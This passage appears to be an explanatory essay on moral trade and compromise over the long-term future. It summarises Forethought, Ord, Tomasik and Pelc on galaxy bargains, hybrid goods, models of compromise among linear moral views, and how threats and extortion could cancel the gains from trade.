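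Ord's baseline is what people would peacefully do on their own, while Tomasik's is a contest for total control. A deal can therefore be much better than Tomasik's baseline and still leave one group worse off than if everyone had kept a share of the universe.

### What people could still trade

Some reasons for trading might disappear in a technologically advanced society. Investors, for example, often trade because they make different predictions, and Forethought suggests that they would disagree less if they all had superintelligent advice. But people could still value different things, which would leave them plenty to trade.

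People might want different resources. Tomasik imagines one group that wants to run simulations of flourishing lives and needs stars for energy, and another that wants to make paperclips and needs planets with iron and carbon. If each starts with half the stars and half the planets, both can do better by trading planets for stars. People might also value different places. In the galaxy example, the majority cares only about the Milky Way.

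Differences in patience can produce even more lopsided trades. Someone who discounts value by 2% a year would give up a million units of value a thousand years from now in exchange for less than a hundredth of a unit today, and someone who doesn't discount the future would gladly accept that trade.

Groups with different attitudes to risk could both gain from trade when nobody can remove the risk. In Forethought's example, even an advanced society might not know whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose each of ten galaxies has a 50% chance of being settled. A cautious group might trade its claims to all ten for four galaxies that are certainly empty. A group that cares only about the average result would accept, because it would expect to get five empty galaxies for its four.

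These gains all come from differences between the parties, but people can also gain by acting together on something they all value slightly. In Forethought's example, 10 billion people agree to fund flourishing civilisations instead of copies of themselves.

### When the same resources can serve two views

Pelc describes an ideal case for moral trade, in which each person cares about one moral issue and is indifferent to everyone else's. If bargaining cost nothing, each person could get everyone else's full cooperation on their own issue by cooperating on all the others. Pelc argues that these people would do as well as a society in which everyone agreed, although that society might achieve more by concentrating its efforts on one issue.

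Trade works when both sides' commitments can be met at once. In Pelc's example, a person can both avoid meat and use only open-source software. But a galaxy filled with one kind of mind has no room for another. Pelc also warns that political polarisation leaves people with less to trade, because they come to disagree along party lines about almost everything.

Two views are *resource-compatible* if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. This can be true even if the best use of those resources on one view is mostly worthless on the other. For example, a hedonist cares only about bliss, while someone else cares mainly about wisdom. Each person's ideal society might contain none of what the other values. But Forethought suggests they could create one society whose members were very blissful and very wise. This would be a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources that both value highly.

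Suppose one person values bliss and another values wisdom, and that a society combining the two would be 90% as good as the best possible one by either person's standards. Suppose also that value grows in proportion to resources. If they split the universe evenly and each built their own ideal society, each would get 50% of what they wanted, whereas filling all of it with the shared society would give each 90%. But if combining bliss and wisdom spoiled both, leaving the shared society only 40% as good, they would do better to split the universe.

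A hybrid good can also change how rival groups divide resources. Tomasik imagines a group that wants paperclips and has twice as much power as a group that wants staples, so they might divide resources two to one. Then someone designs a staple with room for a paperclip inside. The staple-makers wouldn't normally include the paperclip, but they can offer to in return for more than a third of the resources.

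People with similar views don't necessarily find it easier to create hybrid goods. Forethought gives the example of two people who both value worship but believe in different gods, so no single act of worship would satisfy both. Either of them might gain more by trading with an environmentalist who doesn't care about worship.

### The galaxy bargain, step by step

The majority and the total utilitarians in the galaxy example don't need a hybrid good, because they want different places. Suppose the utilitarians are 1% of the population, and everyone starts with an equal share of all 20 billion galaxies, including the Milky Way. Suppose too that the majority values the Milky Way in proportion to how much of it they control. The bargain then works like this:

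| | Majority | Total utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Holds at first | 99% of every galaxy | 1% of every galaxy |
| Wants | The Milky Way | As many galaxies as possible |
| Gives up | Its share of every other galaxy | Their share of the Milky Way |
| Ends up with | The whole Milky Way | Every other galaxy |
| Share of possible value before | 99% | 1% |
| Share of possible value after | 100% | All but one part in 20 billion |

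The utilitarians get nearly 100 times as much value as before, and the majority also gains a little. But if 99% of the Milky Way was already enough for everything the majority wanted, the last 1% would be worth nothing to them, and they would have no reason to sell.

People who already have everything they want might give the other galaxies to the utilitarians, since they would lose nothing by it. But if they also gain nothing, even a slight distaste for strange minds, or for the trouble of negotiating, could make them refuse. Forethought compares moral trade to a multi-millionaire who buys up nearly every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. The other collectors sell because they can spend his money on things they want more, but the utilitarians have nothing to offer people whose wants are already met.

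To trade, the minority needs to offer something the majority still lacks. Nearby resources would work if the majority could use more of the Milky Way. Benefits that arrive sooner might also work. Nobody can reach the Andromeda galaxy in less than about 2.5 million years, so people who want a better life this century might sell their claims to it for a modest payment now. The two sides would have to make the deal while the majority still has unmet wants.

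The utilitarians could also offer security. Suppose control of the universe is still undecided, and the majority has a 90% chance of winning all of it. If both sides agree to the division in the table and can rely on it, the majority's chance of getting the Milky Way rises from 90% to nearly 100%, and the utilitarians' chance of getting almost everything else rises from 10% to nearly 100%. Tomasik compares this kind of deal to insurance. It appeals most to people who want something small and would hate to lose it, such as an egoist who wants a single immortal copy of herself.

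### Whether advanced AI would make bargaining easier

Forethought expects superintelligence to remove much of what prevents moral trade today. People could have enormous numbers of AI delegates with plenty of time to find deals that benefit everyone. Finding and negotiating a trade would take very little effort compared with the gains. Superintelligence might also make "iron-clad contracts" possible, so that people could trade without trusting each other.

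Computers already make bargaining easier, so expecting further improvement is a fairly modest extrapolation. Around the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, simple websites let thousands of people offer to swap votes with strangers in other states. Unbreakable contracts are much more speculative. Two sides might appoint an AI system to enforce their agreement, but both would have to be sure what it would do and that nobody could later alter or overpower it. Tomasik thinks it would be very hard to keep the goals of such complex systems fixed for billions of years. He also worries that one group might gain complete control and be able to break its promises unopposed.

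Distance would make a bargain harder to negotiate and enforce. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, is about 110 million light-years across. If civilisations in distant galaxies sent digital representatives to a congress at its centre, each round of negotiation would take about 110 million years. They could send inspectors to check compliance, but a civilisation that was cheating might destroy them. Tomasik suggests putting members of every group in every galaxy so they can watch each other. He thinks the easiest time to make a bargain is before the first spacecraft leave. People could then assign regions to different groups, or agree on one compromise for every spacecraft to carry out.

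Even a perfectly enforced contract wouldn't show what someone would have done without it. An AI system that could read people's intentions might solve this problem too, but that is another conjecture.

### Whether some trades are wrong

Ord describes a man called Alex who wants to fly from Boston to Paris but worries about climate change. A friend suggests that he pay to offset twice the carbon his flight would emit. Ord sees this as a kind of moral trade within one person, in which Alex gets his holiday and total emissions fall.

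Critics of moral offsets object that doing good doesn't make up for doing wrong. Few people would excuse a murderer who had first paid to prevent two other murders. The objection is weaker for carbon offsets, because a good one may prevent the harm the emissions would have caused, whereas the murderer's victim is still dead. But the objection does apply to some bargains over the future. Someone who believes it is always wrong to create minds for servitude may refuse to sign a treaty that allows this in half of all galaxies, even if it would otherwise happen in every one.

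Ord replies that people can refuse any trade that requires them to break their own moral rules and still have many other trades to choose from. Paul doesn't violate any moral rule by giving up meat. The servitude treaty is harder to judge, because signing it might count as taking part in a wrong or only as failing to prevent one. Many moral views treat taking part as much worse.

Another objection is that a good act loses its worth if someone does it in exchange for something. Ord points out that the threat of prison is worthwhile even when fear is all that stops someone from killing. Following Aristotle, he adds that people can become just or compassionate by getting used to acting that way. If so, trade might eventually bring moral views closer together. Pelc also suggests, in his 2025 draft of *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, that trading may make political opponents more tolerant. But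 in his survey experiment, a completed hypothetical trade had no statistically significant effect.

A trade that satisfies both parties can still be terrible for others, including minds created as a result of the trade. Ord thinks such harms are unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views take part. He also expects most people's moral views to be close enough to the truth that satisfying them usually makes the world better. That could be true even if great futures are a narrow target, but in that case making the world better would not be enough to reach one.

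### People who refuse to bargain

Some people hold certain values sacred and won't trade them for ordinary goods. Tomasik reports that offering people money to give up something sacred, such as a claim to a holy place, can make them less willing to compromise. They may be more open to an offer involving another sacred value. Ord suggests a currency that people could spend only on moral services, which might make them less uneasy about such trades.

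Pelc's surveys suggest that many Americans are less rigid than this, at least about small sums. He asked 2,244 people to imagine that they were about to give $100 to a cause and had met someone about to give $100 to the opposing one. He then asked if they would agree that both should give the money to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital. When the causes were political parties, 86% agreed, and when they were organisations on either side of the abortion debate, 73% did. Pelc also surveyed 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days before the 2024 presidential election. This time the money would go to public parks, and 83% agreed, including 78% of strong partisans.

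Pelc concludes from the first survey that practical worries mattered more than moral ones, because mistrust of the other person was the most common specific concern. But his figures for abortion also support a different reading, because 23% of respondents chose mistrust as their main concern, while 29% chose one of two moral objections. These were that people shouldn't make deals over moral or political beliefs, and that this deal would betray their own. For party donations, 27% chose mistrust and 18% chose one of the moral objections.

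Pelc also told some people beforehand how members of Congress trade votes, expecting this to make the deal seem more normal. Instead, they became less willing to accept it, mainly those who tended to judge actions by duty rather than by consequences. Since the money was imaginary and the charities were hard to dislike, the surveys are weak evidence about whether people would bargain over something they held sacred.

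### Human and non-human successors

Trade might satisfy both people who want the future to stay human and people who would welcome non-human successors. If the first group wants humanity to survive and go on living in its own way, they need very little. Tomasik notes that keeping present-day, Earth-bound humans alive should take few resources compared with those available in space. Humans could keep the Solar System, or even the Milky Way, while the successors settled other galaxies. In return for the space they gave up, humans would mainly want a guarantee that nobody would ever take their home. But the successors might become far more powerful than humans, so this bargain relies heavily on iron-clad contracts, which nobody yet knows how to make.

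Others might want as many human civilisations as possible and see non-human ones as worthless, though not bad. They would then compete with the successors for every galaxy. Both sides could still gain a little if humans preferred habitable planets and digital successors preferred energy from stars. They could gain much more from a hybrid good. If those who want human civilisations care about human values rather than human bodies, they might be happy with successors who kept friendship, humour and family life. Those who favour the successors might not mind these additions, unless they thought that the best minds would have no use for them.

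Trade has least to offer people who think replacing humanity anywhere would be a betrayal. They would think each galaxy the successors settled made the future worse, so keeping the Milky Way wouldn't satisfy them. They might accept a limit on how far the successors could spread rather than no limit at all, but they would still see the result as a loss. If they also held humanity's place in the universe sacred, offering them more galaxies might only make them angrier.

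## How much value a compromise can deliver

A trade can benefit everyone involved and still leave the future far from mostly great. Suppose a trade doubles someone's share of the universe from 1% to 2%. If value is proportional to resources and everyone else's projects are worthless, the future is still worth only 2% of what it could be. Large gains from trade therefore don't show that compromise can replace moral agreement, even if nobody makes threats.

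### Gains from trade and the value of the outcome

Forethought separates four quantities that are easy to confuse:

- how much of the possible gain from trade people actually realise
- the moral gains to all views from the trades that take place
- the gains to the correct view
- the value of the world after trade, judged by the correct view.

Whether compromise has led to a near-best future depends on the value of the world after trade, not on the gains from trade. The galaxy bargain shows how much the two can differ. To add up gains across different views, Forethought suggests asking how many extra resources each side would have needed to do equally well without trading. The majority would have needed the remaining 1% of the Milky Way. The total utilitarians, who began with 1% of 20 billion galaxies, would have needed another 19.8 billion. The combined gain is enormous, and almost all of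 it goes to the utilitarians.

Whether the bargain makes the future better depends on whose moral view is right. Suppose that, without the bargain, the majority would have left its share of the distant galaxies empty, and that a few people with no power to bargain believe those galaxies should stay empty. If those few are right, the bargain could make the future worse.

| If the correct view is | Value before trade | Value after trade |
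|---|---|---|
| The majority's | 99% | 100% |
| Total utilitarianism | 1% | All but one part in 20 billion |
| That distant galaxies should stay empty | 99% | Almost 0 |

If the majority is right, compromise adds very little value, but only because the future was already near-best. If the correct view is instead that the distant galaxies should stay empty, the two sides ruin the future by getting every possible gain from trading with each other. So the value of the future can depend as much on trades between other people as on trades made by those who hold the correct view.

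People with the correct view gain most from compromise when either side can get what it wants without the other giving up much. Forethought gives the example of a minority who care about the welfare of digital beings. If most people don't care much either way and better treatment takes few resources, the minority could secure large improvements through trade. The value of the outcome also depends on how many resources and how much bargaining power people with the correct view have at the start.

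### A model of compromise between linear views

Compromise is hardest when several groups have different linear views. Suppose *n* such groups hold equal shares of the universe, and none of them sees any value in what the others would build. If they divide the universe, each gets 1/*n* of the most it could have. If they fill it with a hybrid good instead, each gets a fraction *h*. (For simplicity, a group's best feasible future is one that uses everything exactly as the group wants.)

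All the groups prefer the hybrid good to division if *h* is greater than 1/*n*. But the future is mostly great by their standards only if *h* is at least 0.5, and near-best only if *h* is at least 0.9.

With 10 groups and an *h* of 0.3, compromise triples each group's result, from 10% to 30%. All 10 groups should accept it, but none gets a mostly-great future. The table shows the results for the same hybrid good with different numbers of groups.

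| Number of groups | Value to each if they divide the universe | Value to each from the hybrid good |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 25% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% |
| 100 | 1% | 30% |

Two equal groups would reject any hybrid good worth less than 50% of the possible value to each, so any hybrid good they chose over division would make the future at least mostly great for both. Adding more groups makes the compromise look better, but only because division gives each group less. The groups can then be delighted with a compromise that loses most of the possible value.

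In a comment under MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, Moorhouse suggested that trade might multiply the value a group with a linear view gets by less when there are few other groups to trade with, though he said he hadn't thought this through. This holds in the model if *h* stays the same, since the hybrid good multiplies each group's value by *nh*. But *h* will probably fall as more groups join, because the same design has to satisfy more people.

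Suppose each extra group's aim makes the design 5% less valuable to everyone else. With ten groups, each could still get 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of the value it would get from a design made for it alone. At most 14 groups could all reach a mostly-great future, and at most three could all reach a near-best one.

Smaller deals wouldn't solve the problem. If the 10 groups formed pairs, and each pair found a hybrid good worth 80% to both members, each pair would fill a fifth of the universe with it. Every group would then get 16%. A group that sees no value outside its own region can't get 50% unless that region covers at least half the universe, so most of the groups would have to agree on a single plan.

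Unequal power complicates even a deal between two groups. Suppose one group holds 60% of the universe and the other 40%, and each thinks a universe filled with their best hybrid good would have 55% of the maximum value. The larger group would refuse to fill the whole universe with it, because it can get 60% without a deal. But the two groups could fill 80% with the hybrid good and let the larger group use the remaining 20% as it likes. The larger group would then get 64% and the smaller one 44%. Both gain, but the future is mostly great only if the larger group has the correct view.

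### Why a good hybrid may not exist

Forethought doubts that groups with linear views that give equal weight to all future times could achieve much more by compromising than by each keeping its own resources. If each group wants something very specific, a single design is unlikely to come close to satisfying two groups. Forethought gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows how much the gains from compromise depend on whether value is fat-tailed.

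Suppose two groups each rate a trillion possible ways to use a galaxy. Their ratings are unrelated, and each group's ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1. About one design in a million scores above 0.999999 for a given group, and about one in a trillion does for both, so the list probably contains roughly one design that is almost perfect for both. With 10 groups, the best shared design would still be worth about 94% of the maximum to each, and the future would be near-best by all 10 views.

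Now suppose value is fat-tailed, with each group's second-best design worth half as much as its best, its third-best a third as much, and so on. Of the trillion designs, the best shared one would rank roughly millionth on both lists, so it would be worth about a millionth of the maximum to each group. Each group would do around 500,000 times better if they split the universe equally and each used its half for its own best design.

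Superintelligent advisers could find the best shared design, but in the fat-tailed case, even that design would not be a good compromise between the groups.

The calculation assumes that the two sets of ratings are unrelated, but they might be related. A mind unusually good at feeling pleasure might also be unusually good at understanding things. People who began with similar values might still like similar designs after long reflection. Engineers could also look for designs that combine what different groups want, instead of choosing from a fixed list.

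Some things people value might take up few resources. Even if value is linear in the number of minds, adding more of the same thing to each mind can add less and less value. Suppose bliss grows in proportion to the part of a mind that produces it, but a tenth of the mind can provide 90% of the wisdom that anyone wants it to have. If the other nine-tenths produced bliss, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom would each get 90% of what they want.

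But if wisdom also grew in proportion to the resources spent on it, the second group would get only 10%. Dividing each mind between the two goods would then be no better than dividing the universe. A hybrid good helps only when the same resources do two jobs, or when a little of something is nearly as good as a lot. (Groups with linear views could also trade if they needed different resources, such as stars and planets.)

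Forethought's pessimism is therefore most convincing for views that want as much as possible of one thing, such as pleasure, from every unit of energy. It is less convincing for people who want as many good lives as possible and have a broad idea of what makes a life good, because they could accept many different societies and let other groups choose among them. But a compromise among many groups has to include those that are hardest to please.

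### Why similar views may gain less from trade

In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob worship different deities, and Claudia is an environmentalist. Annie's views are closer to Bob's, but she has more to gain from trading with Claudia, because Annie's fellow believers could worship in a landscape that Claudia would want to protect. Forethought compares this effect to the "narcissism of small differences".

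Suppose any two of them would each get 50% of their ideal by dividing the universe. If Annie and Claudia can instead create a society that is 75% as good as either one's ideal, both get 1.5 times as much as they would from dividing the universe. If Annie and Bob see no value in each other's worship, they have nothing to gain from a deal.

Smaller gains from trade don't always mean a worse result. Suppose Annie and Bob each think that worship of the other's deity is 60% as good as worship of their own. If they divide the universe equally, each gets 50% from their own half and another 30% from the other half. That makes 80% without any trade, which is more than the 75% Annie could get through her deal with Claudia. She would lose this advantage if she thought that worshipping Bob's deity was worthless or sinful.

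Moral agreement can therefore help even when it is incomplete. The two utilitarians who disagree about calm and intense bliss each think the other's favourite is a tenth as good as their own. If they divided the universe equally, each would get 55%, which is just enough for a mostly-great future. But 10 equal groups could reach 50% only if each thought the others' projects were, on average, at least 44% as good as its own. If value is fat-tailed, most projects will fall far below that.

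### How much the correct view would control

If the correct view is linear and its supporters can't gain much from trading with supporters of other linear views, the value of the future depends largely on how many resources the correct view's supporters control before bargaining starts. We have some reason for optimism, because few people today want to use distant galaxies, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Other people might be happy to sell their claims.

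But many more people could want those galaxies later. Reflecting with the help of superintelligent AI might lead them to linear views. Great wealth could also satisfy all their wants except those without limit, such as collecting galaxies "like stamps", as MacAskill and Moorhouse put it. They list this as one of three big challenges for compromise.

Forethought guesses that if 1 in *N* people are altruistic when the bargaining takes place, then roughly 10 in *N* of the people with approximately linear preferences of any kind are altruists.

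For example, take a population of 10,000 people in which every altruist has linear preferences. If 1 in 100 people is altruistic, the guess implies that these 100 altruists make up 10% of the people with linear preferences, so there are 1,000 such people. If only 1 in 1,000 is altruistic, the 10 altruists make up 1% of the people with linear preferences, so there are again 1,000. Taken literally, the guess implies that one person in 10 will have linear preferences, however rare altruists are.

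The guess is easy to misread as meaning that 10 in *N* people have linear preferences. Altruists would then always make up a tenth of that group, even if hardly anyone was altruistic. The two readings give the same answer when *N* is 100.

Suppose *N* is 100 and everyone has equal power. Altruists start with 1% of the universe. The 90% of people without linear preferences sell their distant galaxies, and everyone with linear preferences buys an equal share of them, which leaves the altruists with about 10% of the universe. This tenfold gain comes from trading with the 90% who are easy to satisfy, not from any agreement with rival groups with linear preferences.

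Altruists also disagree with each other. If they split evenly among five linear views and one of these is correct, the people who hold it control about 2% of the universe after trade, compared with 0.2% before. Unless a hybrid good is available or the other groups create something valuable, the future is about 2% as valuable as the best feasible future.

For a mostly-great future, people with the correct view would need at least half of the universe. Forethought guesses that this would require 1 person in 20 to be altruistic and all of the altruists to hold the correct view. A near-best future would require about 1 in 11. Either share is far smaller than widespread convergence requires, but far larger than one person in a million, which is Forethought's minimum for partial convergence.

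The guess could be too high or too low. The table keeps the share of altruists at 1 in 100, divided among five views, and varies how many people have linear preferences.

| Share of people with linear preferences | Altruists' share of the universe after trade | Correct view's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.2% |

People's present values suggest a low figure, because very few people want a billion galaxies. But the bargaining might happen after people have become enormously rich and reflected for a long time. As in the earlier model of a very rich person's spending, small differences in what people enjoy could then lead many of them to compete for the same galaxies. If everyone had linear preferences, nobody would give up galaxies for little in return.

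When only some people have linear preferences, the first few altruists make the most difference. Suppose another 9% of people want galaxies for other reasons. If 1% of people are altruists, they end up with 10% of the universe. If 10% are altruists, they end up with about 53%, which is only about five times as much. A commenter under the summary argued more generally that, with trade, 10% of power in good hands should be less than 10 times as good as 1%, and MacAskill agreed.

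### Which views would do well

Forethought concludes that if nobody makes threats, trade and compromise lead to a mostly-great future on every view except linear ones. Bounded views do better because they need so few resources. On the bounded view described earlier, where *x* well-used star systems have a value of *x*/(*x* + 1), nine systems are enough for a near-best future. If the universe were divided equally among people, a minority of one person in a million would hold about 10¹⁶ systems.

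Fat-tailed value is also a much smaller problem for people with a bounded view. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, such people can make up for using resources inefficiently by using more of them. If their societies were only a thousandth as good as the best possible ones, they would need 9,000 star systems instead of nine. They might not need to trade if others let them use their share.

This assumes that the rest of the universe contains little that is bad by the minority's standards. Under joint counting, which subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, the bad in other people's projects could outweigh the good in the minority's. Suppose the minority uses its 10¹⁶ systems well, but one in every 10,000 of the others is as bad as a good system is good. Those 10¹⁸ bad systems would make the future worse than extinction if the remaining systems had no value. The minority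 could still do well if most other projects were good or harmless, or if the owners of the harmful ones would give them up for little in return.

On views that count goods and bads separately, a single bad star system is enough to keep the future from being mostly great. Forethought says these views have good prospects if people can prevent threats. That seems too optimistic, because people can cause suffering without threatening anyone. Some might mistreat digital workers to save money, or fill planets with wild animals because they love nature. Anyone who holds such a view would have to persuade or pay everyone in the universe not to do these things, and one refusal could spoil the result.

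| Type of view | Prospects if nobody makes threats | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the value humanity can add, with joint counting | Good | Other people not creating more bad than good |
| Limit on the value humanity can add, with separate counting | Good according to Forethought, but fragile | Almost nobody creating anything bad |
| Limit on the value of the whole universe | Poor, because the view is linear in practice | The same as for linear views |
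| Linear | Poor | Having few linear rivals, or an unusually good hybrid |

A linear view has poor prospects partly because of what its rivals want. In the galaxy bargain, total utilitarians get almost everything they want because everyone else is content with the Milky Way, but they would get very little if most others also wanted as many galaxies as possible for something else.

### What success means for someone unsure which view is correct

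Someone who doesn't know which moral view is correct can't tell how good a compromise is by that view's standards. Forethought suggests that they should also care about the gains to other views, since any of them might be correct. It recommends giving a small share of all resources to views that are easy to satisfy, because this could secure a future that is near-best by the standards of many views. How much this achieves depends on how a person weighs the views against each other.

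Moorhouse and MacAskill's three equally likely views illustrate how much the method matters here. One view has no limits, one has only an upper limit, and one has both an upper and a lower limit. The common-sense utopia near the Sun is worth 0.0001 on the unlimited view and 0.8 on each of the others.

Suppose people can choose between two settlements. The *utopia settlement* creates the common-sense utopia and gives the rest of the universe to projects with no value on any of the three views. The *expansion settlement* uses a tenth of the universe perfectly by the standards of the unlimited view, so its value on that view is 0.1. To sharpen the contrast, suppose it creates nothing of value on the other two views.

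The utopia settlement has a two-in-three chance of being mostly great, while the expansion settlement has no chance. These chances don't depend on how someone compares the size of the stakes on different views. But they don't count the 10% of possible value that the expansion settlement achieves, because it falls below the threshold for a mostly great future. Someone who cares about the total value has to decide how much the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters on each view.

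| Size of this gap on the unlimited view, compared with each of the others | Value of the utopia settlement | Value of the expansion settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 16 times as large | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 times as large | 0.0003 | 0.10 |

Each figure is a weighted average on a scale where 1 means a future as good as any feasible one according to all three views. The utopia settlement falls from more than half of the possible value to almost nothing, although people's lives in it are the same in every row.

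The figure of 10,000 comes from matching the two views at the worst feasible future, which seems equally bad on both. That future has a value of −1 on the unlimited view and −10,000 on the view with only an upper limit. If it is equally bad on both, each unit on the unlimited view must be 10,000 times as large as a unit on the other. These numbers are only illustrative. Equalising the spread of values also makes the gap larger on the unlimited view, by an amount that depends on the probabilities of different futures.

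In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse mention an argument for giving the unlimited view much less influence. Before knowing anything about the universe, someone with that view would most want influence in worlds where people could create far more value than they can in this one, perhaps an infinite amount. In exchange, they would accept very little influence here. If this is right, the utopia settlement could be worth close to 0.8 and the expansion settlement almost nothing.

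Whichever method someone uses, they should apply it to all their decisions. If they compare the views differently for each set of options, they can end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

People could choose a settlement that combines the two, with a common-sense utopia near the Sun and a tenth of the universe for the unlimited view. The utopia adds 0.8 on each of the two limited views, or 1.6 in all. It is worth including as long as the loss on the unlimited view, multiplied by the relative size of that view's stakes, is less than 1.6. If those stakes are 10,000 times as large, people could set aside up to one part in 6,250 of the universe for the utopia.

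Even the whole Milky Way is only one part in 20 billion. The stakes on the unlimited view would have to be 32 billion times as large before giving up the galaxy was too great a sacrifice. Forethought's advice to satisfy the easily satisfied views therefore holds under a very wide range of methods, provided that doing so really takes such a small share of resources. People who weigh the views differently could still disagree about how hard to bargain for the rest of the universe.

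## How threats could cancel the gains

All these results assume that nobody makes threats. To show what threats could do, Forethought imagines that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world would have been better if Alice had never existed.

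Both sides welcome a trade, unlike a threat. When Victoria and Paul exchanged a donation for a vegetarian diet, both thought the deal improved the world, and neither had to prepare to do something terrible to bring it about.

### How to tell a threat from a trade

Imagining the world without Alice is a useful test for extortion, but it can wrongly identify people as extortionists. Suppose she eats meat because she likes it, and Bob pays her to stop. He may still wish she had never existed, because of the animals she has already eaten, but she hasn't threatened him. A rival who outbids him for a galaxy may also make the future worse by his standards without threatening anyone.

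*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as an announcement of a harmful act that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. To tell whether Alice is making a threat, we can ask what she would do if Bob could not pay her. The table applies this test to four cases.

| What Alice does | What she would do if Bob couldn't pay | Trade or threat |
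|---|---|---|
| Takes Bob's money to stop eating meat | Eat meat | Trade |
| Prepares to mistreat animals unless Bob pays | Leave animals alone | Threat |
| Refuses to improve her digital workers' lives unless Bob pays | Leave their lives as they are | Trade |
| Refuses to make the same improvement, which she had already planned, unless Bob pays | Make the improvement | Close to a threat |

The last two cases look the same to Bob, who sees only a refusal. To tell them apart, he would have to know what Alice had planned, just as Victoria would have to know whether Paul was about to give up meat anyway. Imagining a world without Alice doesn't help much, because her workers might never have existed, or Bob might have owned them and treated them well.

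MacAskill accepts that people could threaten to withhold something good that takes few resources to provide, or to destroy something valuable. He worries less about these cases because a threatener can usually get more leverage with the same resources by threatening a specific harm. But he notes that people today have far fewer legal remedies against someone who refuses to do good.

### How much value threats could destroy

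Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and use the other 99% perfectly. If bads weigh the same as goods, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, which is 2 percentage points less than if all resources were used perfectly. If bads weigh 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. MacAskill gives both results in a footnote.

If a share *t* of resources goes to carrying out threats and bads weigh *w* times as much as goods, the future is worth 1 − *t* − *wt*. A weight of 10 could mean that suffering matters 10 times as much as happiness, or only that the same resources can produce 10 times as much suffering as happiness.

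| Weight of bads | Value if threats use 1% | Most that threats can use in a near-best future | Most that threats can use in a mostly-great future | Share at which the future is no better than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.99% |

In draft work that allows for moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads should get roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. With those weights, a future in which 1% of resources went to threats would still be mostly-great if people used the rest perfectly.

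Even if threats use few resources, they could cancel the gains from a compromise that achieves only a small part of the possible value. Suppose the correct moral view is linear, meaning that value is proportional to the resources devoted to creating it. Suppose also that its supporters control a tenth of the universe's resources and everyone else's projects are worthless. If the best possible future is worth 1 and threats use 1% of everyone's resources, the supporters create 0.099. If resources spent on threats destroy ten times as much value as the supporters could create with them, the threats destroy 0.1, which makes the future slightly worse than extinction.

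But MacAskill's calculation assumes the worst kind of threat, one that creates as much bad as possible by the standards of the correct view. Someone might threaten to demolish a rival's shrine, which could matter enormously to the rival but hardly at all by those standards. The 1% is also an assumption, not an estimate of how common threats will be.

Even a small risk of severe threats can matter. Suppose bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, and there is a 5% chance that a tenth of all resources goes toward carrying out threats. If that happened, the future would be worth 0.9 − 10 = −9.1. If the future would otherwise be perfect, this risk lowers its expected value from 1 to 0.495.

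### How threats change the verdict on each view

Without threats, Forethought expects trade to lead to a mostly-great future on every view except linear ones. If a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats, its verdicts are much less hopeful. (The limits in the table apply to the value humanity can add.)

| Type of view | Prospects if people carry out threats |
|---|---|
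| Upper limit, joint counting, bads don't weigh heavily | A mostly-great future is likely |
| Upper limit, joint counting, bads weigh heavily | A mostly-great future is unlikely |
| Upper limit, separate counting, lower limit at least as far from zero | The future is probably worth no more than extinction |
| Upper limit, separate counting, no lower limit or a very distant one | The future is probably worse than extinction |
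| Linear, bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain, and a mostly-great future is unlikely without a good hybrid |
| Linear, bads weigh heavily | A mostly-great future is unlikely |

Threats do the most damage on views that count bads separately from goods, because extra good can't make up for the bad. On the curve used earlier, using 1% of the 10²² star systems to carry out threats would bring the total down to about zero. Using only a billionth of them would still leave 10¹³ bad systems and a total of about zero. On these views, people would have to prevent almost every threat.

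With joint counting, threats that use 1% of resources may do almost no damage or ruin everything. If each bad system cancels out 98 good ones, the good still exceeds the bad by the equivalent of 10²⁰ systems, and the future is near-best. If each cancels out 100, the bad exceeds the good by the same amount, and the future is about as bad as it can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubted joint counting because such a small change can reverse the outcome.

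### What people could lose by giving in

Bob could lose nearly everything to Alice's threats even if she never mistreats an animal. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could keep paying extortionists without extorting anyone themselves.

Suppose Bob has the correct view, which is linear, and controls a tenth of the universe. On his view, bads weigh 10 times as much as goods. If Alice threatens to fill 1% of the universe with suffering, that would cancel out all the good he could do with his tenth. Giving her everything he owns would be no worse than letting her carry out the threat. If he cared less about suffering, she would have less leverage.

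Alice might demand less, but others could then extort Bob too. If 10 extortionists in turn each took a fifth of what Bob had left, he would keep about 11% of his original share, or about 1% of the universe.

Extortion does much less harm if the correct view is bounded and easy to satisfy. In the earlier example, a minority made up of one in every million people had 10¹⁶ star systems and needed only nine. They could hand over 99.9999% of their systems and still have 10 billion.

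### Whether rational people would carry out threats

Once Bob has refused, mistreating the animals uses up Alice's resources and gains her nothing. If both were rational and could predict each other perfectly, she would threaten him only if she knew he would give in. Nobody would then carry out a threat, although extortionists could still take other people's resources.

But the threat works only if Bob believes it, so Alice has a reason to bind herself in advance, perhaps by building an AI system that will carry it out automatically. The technology that makes iron-clad contracts possible might also make such commitments easier. Bob has a similar reason to bind himself to refuse. If both commit before learning of the other's commitment, the animals suffer even though Alice gains nothing.

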